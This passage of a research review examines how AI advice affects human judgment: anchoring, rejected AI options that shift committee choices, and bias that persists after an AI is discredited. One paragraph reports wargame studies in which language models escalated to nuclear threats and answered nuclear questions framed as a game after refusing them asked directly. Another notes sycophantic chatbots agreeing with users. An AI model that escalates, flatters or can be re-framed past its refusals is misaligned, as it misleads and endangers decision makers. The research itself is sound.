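The measure of reliance can also show influence where there was none. It divides the change in an expert's estimate by that change plus the remaining distance to the AI's figure, ignoring the direction of both. If an expert first says 40, sees an AI figure of 60 and then says 30, the measure is 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, although the expert moved away from the advice. Experts who look at an image again after two weeks will often give a slightly different answer regardless of the advice, and that change also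 scores above zero.

The researchers also ran a regression, which takes direction into account. But the AI's figure and the expert's second estimate both depend on the same tissue, so some of the influence attributed to the AI may come from the expert looking again. The researchers could have estimated how much by having a group judge the images twice without AI. To isolate anchoring, they could have shown experts a figure that the AI had produced for a different image, and told them it came from a different image.

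### When people push away from advice

Seeing advice can also move people's estimates away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who formed their own estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw it first adjusted away from it, and fewer of them ended up close to it. Their confidence in the advice helped explain the difference, which suggests that people who distrust an advisor might adjust further away from its advice.

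People can move away from advice and still be anchored by it. Suppose someone who would have estimated 95 unaided sees advice of 200 before thinking about the question. They decide that 200 is too high and settle on 150, which is 50 points below the advice but still 55 points above their unaided estimate. If the advice had been a good figure, such as 100, the same habit might have taken them to 80, further from that figure than their unaided estimate of 95.

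The second half of this example shows why the push-away effect is harmful. *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, reports that people who made their own judgment before seeing advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. Those who saw it first were influenced more by bad advice and, unlike the others, pushed away from good advice. Both groups still did better than people who received no advice.

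### How weak the pull of a useless number can be

Some research suggests that plainly useless numbers may have little effect on estimates. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for unpublished studies. But the evidence pointed to weaker effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number or when people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

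Comparisons between studies can mislead, because studies that use random numbers may differ in other ways too. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore varied the conditions within a single preregistered project with 1,968 participants. The results support the meta-analysis's finding that less informative anchors have weaker effects, but not its finding on incentives, which made little or no difference.

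The effect also seems to depend on what people are estimating. In one experiment, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die to generate a price for a bottle of wine, said whether they would sell at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The random price had no detectable effect on their answers. People may know better what they want for a bottle of wine than how long a shoplifter should spend in prison, so they may rely less on a starting number.

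Advice that someone truly believes to be useless therefore probably has a real but modest anchoring effect, and sometimes none. A distrusted AI's advice is seldom equivalent to a random number, however, because even people who think poorly of the system may suspect that its figure contains some information. Schultze's participants gave some credence even to numbers that he had told them were random. It is safer to expect a distrusted AI's advice to have an influence between that of a random number and that of a poor human advisor.

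### Whether distrust is a protection

Distrust might protect people by making them think of reasons why a number is wrong. Research on language offers some support for this. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein reported in 2004 that people who had just seen an untrustworthy face were quicker to recognise words that clashed with the previous word, while those who had seen a trustworthy face were quicker to recognise words that matched it. If distrust of an AI has the same effect, it should weaken the process that made incriminating arguments easier to recall in the sentencing experiments.

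But reading a word is very different from setting a budget, and anchors may not work mainly through the arguments they bring to mind. The metastudy's results fitted that explanation less well than the simpler idea that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. Efforts to counteract anchoring did reduce it, so telling people to argue against a figure may be worth trying even if distrust alone doesn't lead them to do it.

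Just knowing about the danger seems to help much less. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated three well-known anchoring experiments with 657 people and found no evidence that warning them beforehand changed the anchoring effect. A committee chair who tells members not to let the AI's number influence them is giving this kind of warning.

### Numbers too extreme to believe

Some legal researchers argue that a plaintiff who asks for a ridiculous sum loses credibility and receives less than a moderate demand would have brought, which they call a boomerang effect. Bystranowski's team cite two studies that support this view and two in which awards still moved towards extremely high demands. Their metastudy also found that more extreme anchors had larger effects.

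This fits the evidence that people gave less weight to advice far from their own estimates but often moved further in response to it. The anchoring index can be low even when the anchor shifts an estimate by a large amount. If a demand for $1 million leads to an award of $300,000 and a demand for $10 million leads to one of $500,000, the plaintiff gains $200,000 by exaggerating, but the index is only 200,000 ÷ 9,000,000, or 0.02.

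*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers a reason why a number people don't believe might still influence their estimates. Its experiments suggest that an anchor makes estimates far from it feel extreme, and that people avoid giving such answers. Someone who would ordinarily have said 40 may find 40 oddly low after hearing 200 and say 60 instead, without believing that 200 could be right. On this account, showing that the AI's figure was baseless would not be enough to remove its influence, because the person would also need to feel comfortable giving an answer far from it.

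People probably dismiss a number as absurd more readily when they know the subject well, so a hostile advisor can exaggerate most on unfamiliar questions.

### Writing down an answer before seeing the advice

The obvious remedy is to decide before looking at the advice. Rader and colleagues' results support this for human advice, and there is good reason to expect it to help with AI advice too. Marcoccia and colleagues infer from their film-trivia experiments that the AI's advice replaced some answers people knew or could have worked out. Someone who has already written down an answer can at least compare it with the AI's.

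Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of order directly in 2022, with 19 veterinary radiologists who were looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

One would expect this if a person's first answer also acts as an anchor. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this among the likely reasons people give advice too little weight, since they stay close to their initial estimate and don't think hard enough about the alternative. That drawback is worth accepting when the advisor is hostile, but it could make decisions worse when the AI is usually right despite its poor reputation.

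People who decide before seeing the AI's advice can still be influenced by it. The undergraduates who followed a consistently wrong AI had already given their own answers, as had the physicians who changed their doses after advice they considered unsafe. A first answer is also easy to abandon if the person put little effort into it. An organisation could guard against this by keeping the first answers and requiring a reason for any change, although people can usually think of a reason.

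A decision maker's first estimate can also influence the advice they receive. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to reveal their view when they ask for advice, which anchors the advisor. Their argument concerns human advisors, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could cause the same problem. Someone might estimate a repair bill at £40,000, ask an AI whether £40,000 sounds right, and take its agreement as independent support. They could avoid this by leaving their own figure out of the question.

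Writing down a number first works only if the decision maker already knows what the number should measure. If each member of the transport committee had written down how many routes to close before opening the AI's plan, they would have been partly protected from the pull of its figure of 12. But closing routes was the AI's idea. To protect themselves from the influence of that idea too, they would have had to write down how they meant to close the budget gap before they asked the AI anything.

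## How a rejected option can change the choice among the rest

The AI's plan for 12 closures could have changed how the transport committee compared its other options, even if the members voted the plan down and the number 12 did not sway them. Four closures might have seemed moderate beside 12, or an hour spent debating the plan might have made saving money seem more important than keeping passengers. Option-space contamination is a change in the choice among the remaining options caused by a proposed option that the decision maker rejected. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Psychologists and marketing researchers have named several effects that could produce it, but they have mostly studied them in people choosing between products.

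### Contamination, anchoring and useful discovery

Unlike anchoring, contamination can happen without any numbers. A proposal to abolish night buses, for example, might make a fare rise look more acceptable. Anchoring and contamination are hard to separate when the options lie on a scale, because either could move a committee from choosing no closures to choosing four.

People can also learn from a proposal they reject. The committee might have learned from the AI's plan that two routes run almost empty. *Decision Structuring with Phantom Alternatives* (Farquhar and Pratkanis, 1993) makes a similar point about phantom alternatives, which are options that look real but are unavailable when people decide. Phantoms can help people see the boundaries of a problem and think of new options, but they can also lead to biased and worse decisions.

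One way to tell whether a rejected option informed a decision or merely biased it is to ask whether the decision makers would endorse the shift if they knew its cause. Suppose a committee rejects an AI system's plan to close 12 bus routes, closes four instead, and then learns that comparable committees that never saw the plan closed none. The members can stand by their decision if the plan drew their attention to empty buses, but it is much harder to defend if they can say only that four closures seemed reasonable after 12.

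People can usually think of a reason for what they have already done, so their endorsement of their own choice is weak evidence. A stricter test is to give their reasons to a committee that has never seen the rejected plan. If the reasons persuade that committee too, the plan probably led to a real discovery.

### How extreme options get into the discussion

The argument that rejected AI options contaminate important decisions has four premises:

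1. AI systems put extreme options in front of decision makers.
2. The set of options affects which one people choose.
3. Rejecting an option does not remove its effect.
4. The effect holds for experts, for groups and when the stakes are high.

Much of the evidence that AI systems propose extreme options comes from wargames. Lamparth and others compared language models with human experts in a wargame in 2024. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. All of them made nuclear threats, fewer used tactical nuclear weapons, and full nuclear war was rare. None made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. If models gave advice in the same way, they would extend the range of options towards escalation but not towards compromise.

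But these models were choosing moves in a game, and the same model may behave differently as an advisor. The wording of the request also affects whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons. All nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game, with options from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch).

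AI systems can produce extreme options, but these simulations don't show how often such options reach real decision makers. A staff member often decides which of an AI's suggestions go before a committee. That person could filter out the extreme ones, or deliberately include one to make a favoured plan look moderate.

### Why the middle option gains

The best-known evidence that the set of options affects choice comes from *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989). In its main experiment on this question, 372 students chose between products that traded off two features. For example, a calculator with more functions was also more likely to need repair. Simonson varied which calculators were on the list, so the same one was in the middle of the range for some students and at one end for others.

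Of the students offered a calculator with 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair, 48 per cent chose it when it was the middle option and 26 per cent when it was at one end of the range. Across 11 such comparisons, being in the middle raised a product's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Simonson called this the compromise effect. He suggested that people who are unsure how much each feature matters choose the middle option because they can easily justify it, to themselves or others, as offering some of both features.

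Later research supports the effect but shows that its size is hard to predict. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The effect varied greatly with the design of the experiment and tended to be weaker, for example, when people had to trade price against quality.

Contrast may also explain why an extreme option helps a moderate one. Closing four routes may feel mild to someone who has just considered closing 12. Unlike the compromise effect, contrast changes how people see the moderate option itself, so they should rate four closures as less drastic even when nobody asks them to choose.

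An AI that supplies many options might make people more willing to choose an extreme one. *Seemingly More Extreme*, which reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. Larger sets are more likely to contain several extreme options, which makes each of them seem less unusual. A committee that would dismiss a single drastic plan might therefore take it more seriously if it were one of four drastic plans on a list of ten.

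Laboratory effects do not always appear in real markets. One example is the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes the option that beats it more popular. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, tested for it in more than 140,000 searches on a flight-booking site. For some searches, the site recommended an extra flight that was plainly worse than either the cheapest or the fastest recommended one. This made no general difference to which recommended flights people chose.

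A committee with three options on its agenda is more like a laboratory participant than like these travellers, who could look through many other flights or leave for another site. The extra flight was inferior rather than extreme, so the result doesn't contradict the compromise effect. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an effect found with students and short lists will appear in a real decision.

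### What remains after an option is gone

In Simonson's experiment, students could read about some options but not choose them. Half of the students preferred an apartment six miles away to a better-kept one 11 miles away. When the list also described a shabbier apartment one mile away, marked as unavailable, the apartment at six miles became the middle option, and 66 per cent chose it.

Rafai and colleagues cite field research by Wessel and others (2018), which found that sold-out early offers on a crowdfunding site affected which of the remaining offers people chose.

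Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?*, studied what happens when people lose an option they had considered a real possibility. Some students learned at once that one of three options was unavailable. Others learned this only after choosing from all three, or at least thinking about which they preferred. The table shows how many finally chose the remaining option most similar to the unavailable one.

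| What students chose between | Told at once that the option was unavailable | Told after considering it |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates | 19% | 39% |
| Presidential candidates, second study | 39% | 58% |
| Beers, with a better but much dearer one withdrawn | 61% | 87% |
| Beers, with an equally good but cheaper one withdrawn | 45% | 64% |
| Health plans, cruises, housing and cars | 34% | 50% |

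Both groups in each study knew about the withdrawn option, so neither shows how people would have chosen without hearing of it. Only the study with the cheaper beer has something close to that comparison, because 33 other students had chosen between the two remaining beers without hearing of a third. The share choosing one of those two beers was 42 per cent among these students, 45 per cent among those who learned at once that the third was unavailable, and 64 per cent among those who considered the third first. Mentioning the missing beer seems to have made little difference, but considering it as a real possibility made a large one. If the same is true of AI proposals, a committee that ruled out a plan before debating it would be less affected than one that debated it at length. But Simonson's unavailable apartment affected choices without any such debate, perhaps because it lay at the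 end of the range.

Students in the cheaper-beer study also explained their choices. Those who had considered the third beer said quality had mattered more to them than price, whereas the others weighed the two about equally. Their ratings of how expensive and how good the remaining beers were did not shift in the way contrast would predict. The withdrawn option seems to have changed what students cared about rather than how they saw the other beers. Similarly, a debate about 12 closures might leave a committee more concerned with savings.

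Students who had considered the third beer also found their final choice easier to justify (9.1 out of 11, compared with 7.9). A committee may therefore defend its decision confidently even if the rejected plan improperly influenced it.

These students, though, lost an option rather than rejecting it. Most of the shift came from those who had wanted the withdrawn option and took the nearest substitute. In the cheaper-beer study, 76 per cent first chose the beer that later became unavailable, and 79 per cent of them moved to the similar one. None of the 11 students who had first chosen the dissimilar beer switched. A committee that never wanted the AI's plan is more like those 11 students than like the rest. But the 11 students' choices don't show that an unwanted option is harmless, because these students may have had the firmest preferences from the start.

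The study with the more expensive beer comes closer to testing a rejected option, because only 13 per cent of students chose that beer when they could. It cost $8.05, and the others cost $6.50 and $4.40. When all three could be chosen, 74 per cent of students chose the $6.50 beer, which was then the middle option, compared with 61 per cent of those who had learned at once that the $8.05 beer was unavailable. This is the pattern that contamination predicts, but with about 30 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

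Here the decision makers reject options themselves, unlike in the sepsis experiment, where physicians avoided good treatments that an AI had wrongly warned against.

### When saying no makes people say yes

The door-in-the-face technique depends on rejection. Someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. Cialdini and others first demonstrated it in 1975 by asking some people for two years of community service and, after they refused, for a single afternoon. According to JoVE, a publisher of science-education videos, these people agreed to the afternoon more often than people asked only for the afternoon.

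Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), and the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that the replication succeeded. There is weaker evidence that people go on to do what they agreed to. According to the University at Buffalo, an analysis of more than 80 studies by Feeley and others found that the technique works well for getting verbal agreement but affects behaviour less than Cialdini had claimed.

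The usual explanation for the technique is that people feel they should return a concession. The same person has to make both requests, so that the smaller one looks like a concession. The technique therefore poorly explains why a committee rejects 12 closures and then comes up with four by itself, since nobody has conceded anything.

A chatbot whose plan was refused could win support for four closures by proposing them instead, if people feel obliged to return a machine's concessions. A manager who wanted four closures all along could also argue for the AI's plan, let the committee reject it and then offer four as a compromise.

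### Experts, groups and high stakes

The premise that contamination affects expert groups making important decisions has the least support of the four. Simonson studied students making hypothetical choices alone, as did Hedgcock and colleagues. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, found that an experiment's design influenced the compromise effect much more than its participants' characteristics did. This gives some reason to expect the effect in other groups, but it doesn't establish that generals or transport planners behave as the students did.

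Rafai and colleagues point out that strong prior preferences greatly limit the attraction effect. If the same is true of contamination, experts should resist it on familiar questions. But a crisis is often unfamiliar even to experts, so they may not have a firm preference when the AI's proposal arrives.

Small amounts of money don't seem to remove such effects. Simonson cites two studies in which the attraction effect persisted even though participants played one of their chosen gambles and received the winnings. But laboratory gambles are weak evidence about decisions such as whether to impose a blockade. The flight-booking experiment also found no attraction effect, whether the stakes were high or low.

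Members of a group also have to justify their choices to one another. Simonson told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain. In a pilot with 147 students, this significantly strengthened the compromise effect. In the main experiment, it barely changed the compromise effect but strengthened the attraction effect. Accountability to others therefore doesn't seem to protect much against these effects, and it may make a safe-looking option more appealing.

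Thinking about regret may help more. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* reports that drawing people's attention to possible regret reduces or eliminates the attraction effect. The chair of the transport committee could ask members how they would feel a year after approving four closures if passengers had complained and the savings had been small. Nobody would need to mention the 12 closures, which are irrelevant to whether four are justified.

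### A crisis team that rejects the harshest response

Suppose a government team has to respond to a hostile act by another country. Its options are a formal protest (1), sanctions (2), a blockade (3), a limited strike (4) or a full-scale attack (5). Without AI, the team would consider only 1 to 3. An AI recommends 5, the members reject that option as reckless, and they settle on 3. Not all of the possible mechanisms predict that choice.

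| Mechanism | How the rejected attack could affect the team | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | The range now runs from 1 to 5, so 3 is in the middle instead of 2 | Towards 3 |
| Contrast | A blockade looks mild beside an attack | Towards 3 |
| Changed priorities | Debating an attack makes showing strength seem more important | Towards 3 or 4 |
| Door in the face | The person who argued for 5 offers 3 as a concession | Towards 3 |
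| Lost credibility | The AI's recklessness discredits the whole case for using force | Towards 1 |
| Alarm | The proposal makes members think about how the crisis could escalate | Towards 1 |

The compromise effect predicts that the team will choose 3 only if the members still treat 5 as the end of the range. If they dismiss both military options and consider only the first three, the middle is 2 again. Changed priorities could lead the team past 3 to the limited strike, because it is the closest remaining substitute for an attack. Anchoring would also pull the team towards the higher steps if the members thought of the steps as numbers.

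Some evidence for a loss of credibility comes from online recommendations. In *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023) added a decoy, an option meant to make a particular target more attractive, to lists of recommendations. *Personalization and the Decoy Effect* (2021), an earlier report on this research, describes an experiment with a real film recommendation system. The decoy increased demand for the target when everyone received the same recommendations, but reduced it when the recommendations were personalised. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that a poor recommendation can make people doubt the system's reliability.

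A team that already distrusts an AI might react in the same way, especially if the AI also recommended the milder forms of force. The team might be less likely to retreat if one of its own members had suggested a blockade, because the AI's bad judgment would then be no reason to doubt the idea.

Because the mechanisms work in opposite directions, their effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose that, of 100 teams without AI, 20 choose step 1, 60 choose step 2 and 20 choose step 3. Of 100 comparable teams that reject an AI's recommendation, 40 then choose step 1, 20 choose step 2 and 40 choose step 3. The average is 2 in both groups, so a study that reported only averages would find no influence. But the recommendation changed the choices of at least 40 teams in the second group.

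These figures also show why a single case is hard to judge. Of the 40 teams that chose a blockade after rejecting an attack, as many as 20 might have chosen it anyway. The record of a team's meeting wouldn't show whether that team was one of them.

### Experiments with options that an AI generated

The clearest evidence that AI-generated options change people's choices comes from cases where people accepted those options. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 young adults to name a major decision they faced and the two options they were considering. Some then talked to AI simulations of themselves 30 years older, with an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice. Each simulation represented a future in which they had chosen one of the options.

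For 40 of the participants, the system also invented a third option based on their goals and values. Someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet an older self who had become a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 (20 per cent) ended up preferring the new option. In a control group of 37 who thought about their decision without AI, one person (2.7 per cent) ended up preferring something other than the original two options.

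Many of the eight would probably endorse the change if they knew its cause, since the AI had shown them a possibility that fitted their own goals. The vivid conversation may also have persuaded some of them more than the idea's merits justified. In both cases they adopted the AI's idea, so the change does not count as contamination.

The other 32 people are more relevant to contamination, because they were given the third option and did not choose it. Another group in the experiment talked to simulations of only their two original options. Comparing the two groups would give a first indication of whether the unwanted option affected the choice between the others. But the second group had only 38 people, and those who turn down a new option may differ from others to begin with.

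Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether people prefer the middle options in the kind of picture grid that image generators produce. Fifty people saw sets of eight posters, ranging from sparse to busy, and picked the one they liked most. They chose one of the two central posters 56 per cent of the time when the posters varied widely in style and 34 per cent of the time when the posters were similar, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Chen and Jiao concluded that more varied sets push people towards the centre.

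The way the researchers built the sets undermines this conclusion. The sets of similar posters contained four central posters, but the researchers counted only two of them. If people divided their choices evenly among all four, they chose a central poster about 68 per cent of the time, more often than in the varied sets. People did favour central posters in the varied sets, but they may have done so because they disliked very sparse or very busy ones. The researchers also made the posters by hand to control how much they varied, so the experiment provides little evidence about AI as a source.

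People can reject unusual AI options too readily. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), Xu, Martelaro and McComb asked 156 students, including 29 drone hobbyists, to pick the best of several AI-generated drone designs. The students preferred conventional, symmetrical drones, and they identified the best designs most accurately when they saw performance figures without pictures. Longer lists also made them less accurate. An AI that adds extreme options to a list could therefore worsen a decision just by making the good options harder to find.

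Design fixation is the tendency to stay close to examples one has seen. Xu and colleagues trace the idea to 1991 research by Jansson and Smith, and Chen and Jiao cite a more recent study in which seeing AI-generated images while generating ideas increased fixation and made people's thinking less varied. Fixation affects which options people think of, whereas the compromise effect and contrast affect how they choose among them.

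Fixation could keep the transport committee from ever returning to its earlier ideas after rejecting the plan. Its members would then have a shorter list of options than a committee that never saw the plan, and they might not notice that anything was missing.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A search found no experiment in which people reject an extreme AI option and then choose among the rest. Researchers could run one with the crisis scenario. Every team would read the same file describing steps 1 to 4 and could also propose its own response.

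Some teams, chosen at random, would never hear of a full-scale attack, and their choices would be the unaided baseline. Others would receive an AI's recommendation to launch one, then debate it, vote on it and choose a response. The difference between the two groups' choices would show the total effect of the proposal, including any moves towards 1.

Further groups could show what caused the effect. If teams reacted differently to the same recommendation from a human advisor, the source would matter. If an attack that the file listed as already ruled out shifted choices in the same way, the effect would not depend on debating the attack. A group whose AI recommended sanctions would show how much of the effect came from receiving any AI advice. The researchers could also tell half of the teams in each AI group that the system had a poor record, to test whether distrust weakens the effect or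 reverses it.

Researchers would have to avoid comparing only the teams that rejected the attack with the baseline. If 10 of 100 teams accepted it, and those were the most aggressive teams, the remaining 90 would look more cautious than the baseline even if the proposal had not affected them. The safest solution is to propose an option that almost every team in a pilot rejected, and to include all the teams in the analysis.

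The experiment would need about 140 teams of four, or 560 people, in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 35 per cent in the share of teams choosing a blockade. Starting with individuals would be much cheaper, but the researchers would then have to test separately whether team discussion strengthens or corrects the effect.

Before choosing, each team should list the responses it is considering, rate the severity of each, and rate how much each of the team's aims matters. A shorter list than the baseline teams produce would suggest fixation. Lower severity ratings would suggest contrast, and greater concern with showing strength would suggest changed priorities. After the decision, the researchers could tell the teams what the baseline teams had chosen and let them reconsider. If some teams still chose a blockade, the researchers could show their written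 reasons to new teams that had never heard of the attack and see whether the new teams were persuaded.

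## Whether influence survives once the AI is discredited or removed

People who lose faith in an AI system can switch it off, attack its reliability in general, or refute a specific claim it made. The transport committee could cancel its subscription, hear from other cities that the system gives poor advice, or discover that the passenger figures behind the 12 closures were wrong. Switching the system off stops new advice, but people keep what they have already learned from it. A general attack gives them a reason to doubt everything the system produced but doesn't show which parts were wrong. A refutation shows that one claim was wrong, but people may keep the conclusions they drew from it.

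### Continued influence and the sleeper effect

The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep relying on information after reading its retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Participants read a news report about a waterworks that has stopped taking water from a river because of dead fish. They first read that a pharmaceutical company dumped toxic chemicals in the river, and later that there is no evidence against the company. Afterwards they still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility.

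Psychologists have two main explanations, and both could be true. One is that people build a mental model of what happened and revise it only partly, because removing the company from it would leave the dead fish unexplained. The other is that they remember both the accusation and the retraction, but the accusation comes to mind more easily. In line with the first explanation, a retraction works better when it offers another cause, though even then some of the effect often remains.

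In the sleeper effect, a message that people have learned to doubt regains its influence as they forget the reason for doubting it. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, found that warnings about fake news helped briefly but that bias returned with time. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of why repeated statements seem truer, notes that this effect should grow over time if people forget where they met a statement, but fade if it depends on recent familiarity.

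Suppose that committees close no routes if they never see the AI's plan, and intend to close six if they take it seriously. If the committees planning six closures learn that the system is unreliable and cut the number to two, those two are continued influence. If the number later rises to four because members have forgotten the system's poor record, the extra two are a sleeper effect. Researchers can detect this only by measuring people's choices at least twice after the AI is discredited. None of the experiments below followed people for days or weeks, so they provide little evidence about sleeper effects.

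### After the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after the AI is removed. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and participants only had to judge which colour was more common.

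Some participants saw an AI's verdict above each picture. In the first two experiments, the AI classified 50 of the 60 pictures correctly but always misclassified the ten critical ones, in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. The right answer was easy enough to see, since people working alone misclassified only about 6 per cent of these pictures.

In the second experiment, with 199 people, participants assisted by the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the critical pictures. They then classified 25 more pictures without it and still got 18 per cent of the critical ones wrong, compared with 5 per cent for people who had never had its help. Five of the new pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had used the AI gave the answer that fitted its bias on an average of 2.9 of these five, compared with 2.2 for those who hadn't.

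In the third experiment, one group began with the AI and misclassified 37 per cent of the critical pictures, then 33 per cent after the researchers switched it off. The other group began alone with an error rate of 7 per cent, which rose to 37 per cent when the AI came on, so having just done the task well by themselves did not protect them. Yet 81 per cent of the participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

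Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either learned a slightly wrong rule from the AI or stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. Inattention alone would not explain why they leaned towards the AI's answer on the evenly divided pictures, so they probably learned something from it. But the fall from 35 to 18 per cent in the second experiment shows that they could unlearn some of it quickly.

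The task is much more like routine screening, in which one person makes many similar judgments while seeing an AI's verdicts, than a committee's single decision about a budget. The participants were lay people with no experience of the invented disease, whereas a radiologist can draw on years of earlier cases. They also had good reason to trust the AI, which was right five times in six. In the second experiment, people who made more errors on the critical pictures also rated the AI as more accurate (a correlation of 0.61), so sceptics may have absorbed less of its bias. There was no such correlation in the third experiment.

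### How bias builds up through repeated advice

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured how an AI's bias spreads to judgments that people make before seeing its advice. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI called about 65 per cent of the sets sad, although only half were.

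Participants judged each set before seeing the AI's answer. Over 300 rounds, the share they called sad rose from 51 per cent in the first block to 61 per cent in the last. People who saw other participants' answers, which were less biased than the AI's, showed no such rise. The AI's reputation also contributed to the rise. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as another person's, the share rose only to 55 per cent.

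People who are told to write down their own answer before looking at the AI's may still be influenced by its advice on earlier cases. By the two-hundredth case, they have already seen 199 pieces of advice. Researchers who use these first answers as a baseline could therefore underestimate the AI's influence. A separate group that never uses the AI avoids the problem.

In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by an average of 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points over 30 rounds, and by about 5 in a longer version. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found the two effects were equally large.

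The AI was still giving advice between judgments in both tasks, so neither shows what happens after it is removed. In a further experiment that tested this, participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. When they chose again without the pictures, they picked White men 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent before seeing the pictures. Participants who had looked at abstract patterns instead did not show this increase. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long such changes last.

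### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A simple remedy is to warn people before they start. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tried this with the same tissue pictures. In their first experiment, students who read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the critical pictures with the AI on and 7 per cent after it was off. Those who read that 80 per cent were correct misclassified 20 per cent and then 13 per cent. Students who read neither statement misclassified 29 per cent and then 19 per cent.

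Stressing the errors seems to have worked best, but the evidence for this is limited. The only groups that differed significantly were the students who read about errors and those who read nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. After the AI was turned off, no groups differed significantly.

The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning roughly halved errors on the critical pictures, from 30 to 17 per cent with the AI on and from 28 to 14 per cent afterwards. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI.

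| Group in the third experiment | Errors on critical pictures, AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Had the AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference, and people who had received it made eight times as many errors as people working alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped once the AI was off, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI, whereas the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The third experiment therefore doesn't establish that the warning reduced the remaining bias, although the second experiment supports that conclusion.

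In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of the participants who had the AI reported noticing errors, and they put its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17. Their general opinion of the AI was about right, but they seem to have missed that all its errors were on one kind of picture. A warning about that kind of picture might have helped more than a warning about AI in general. Feedback on individual answers, which protected people from a consistently wrong chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, might also have revealed the pattern.

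### Discrediting the source or refuting the claim

People can assess a written argument separately from the track record of the AI that produced it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,223 American adults. Most read a misleading ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with claims about the economics and with statements such as "I trust AI-generated content". A control group read nothing misleading.

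Before reading the article, some participants in the first experiment read a passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes make things up. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their views about as much as the views of participants who had not read the passage. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect on trust or on the article's influence. Whether the article was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human author also made no significant difference.

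The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer passage that specifically warned of such inventions. It also tested a refutation placed after the article. The refutation told participants that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it outlined common criticisms of trickle-down economics.

| What participants received with the AI article | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article |
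|---|---|---|
| Passage discrediting AI | Lower | No significant reduction |
| Refutation | No significant change | Reduced |
| Both | Lower | No longer detectable |

Refuting the article had a larger effect than discrediting AI (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.25), but the difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that doing both reduced people's reliance on the article more than doing either alone. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a sceptical reader who knows little about economics needs the refutation to tell which arguments are wrong.

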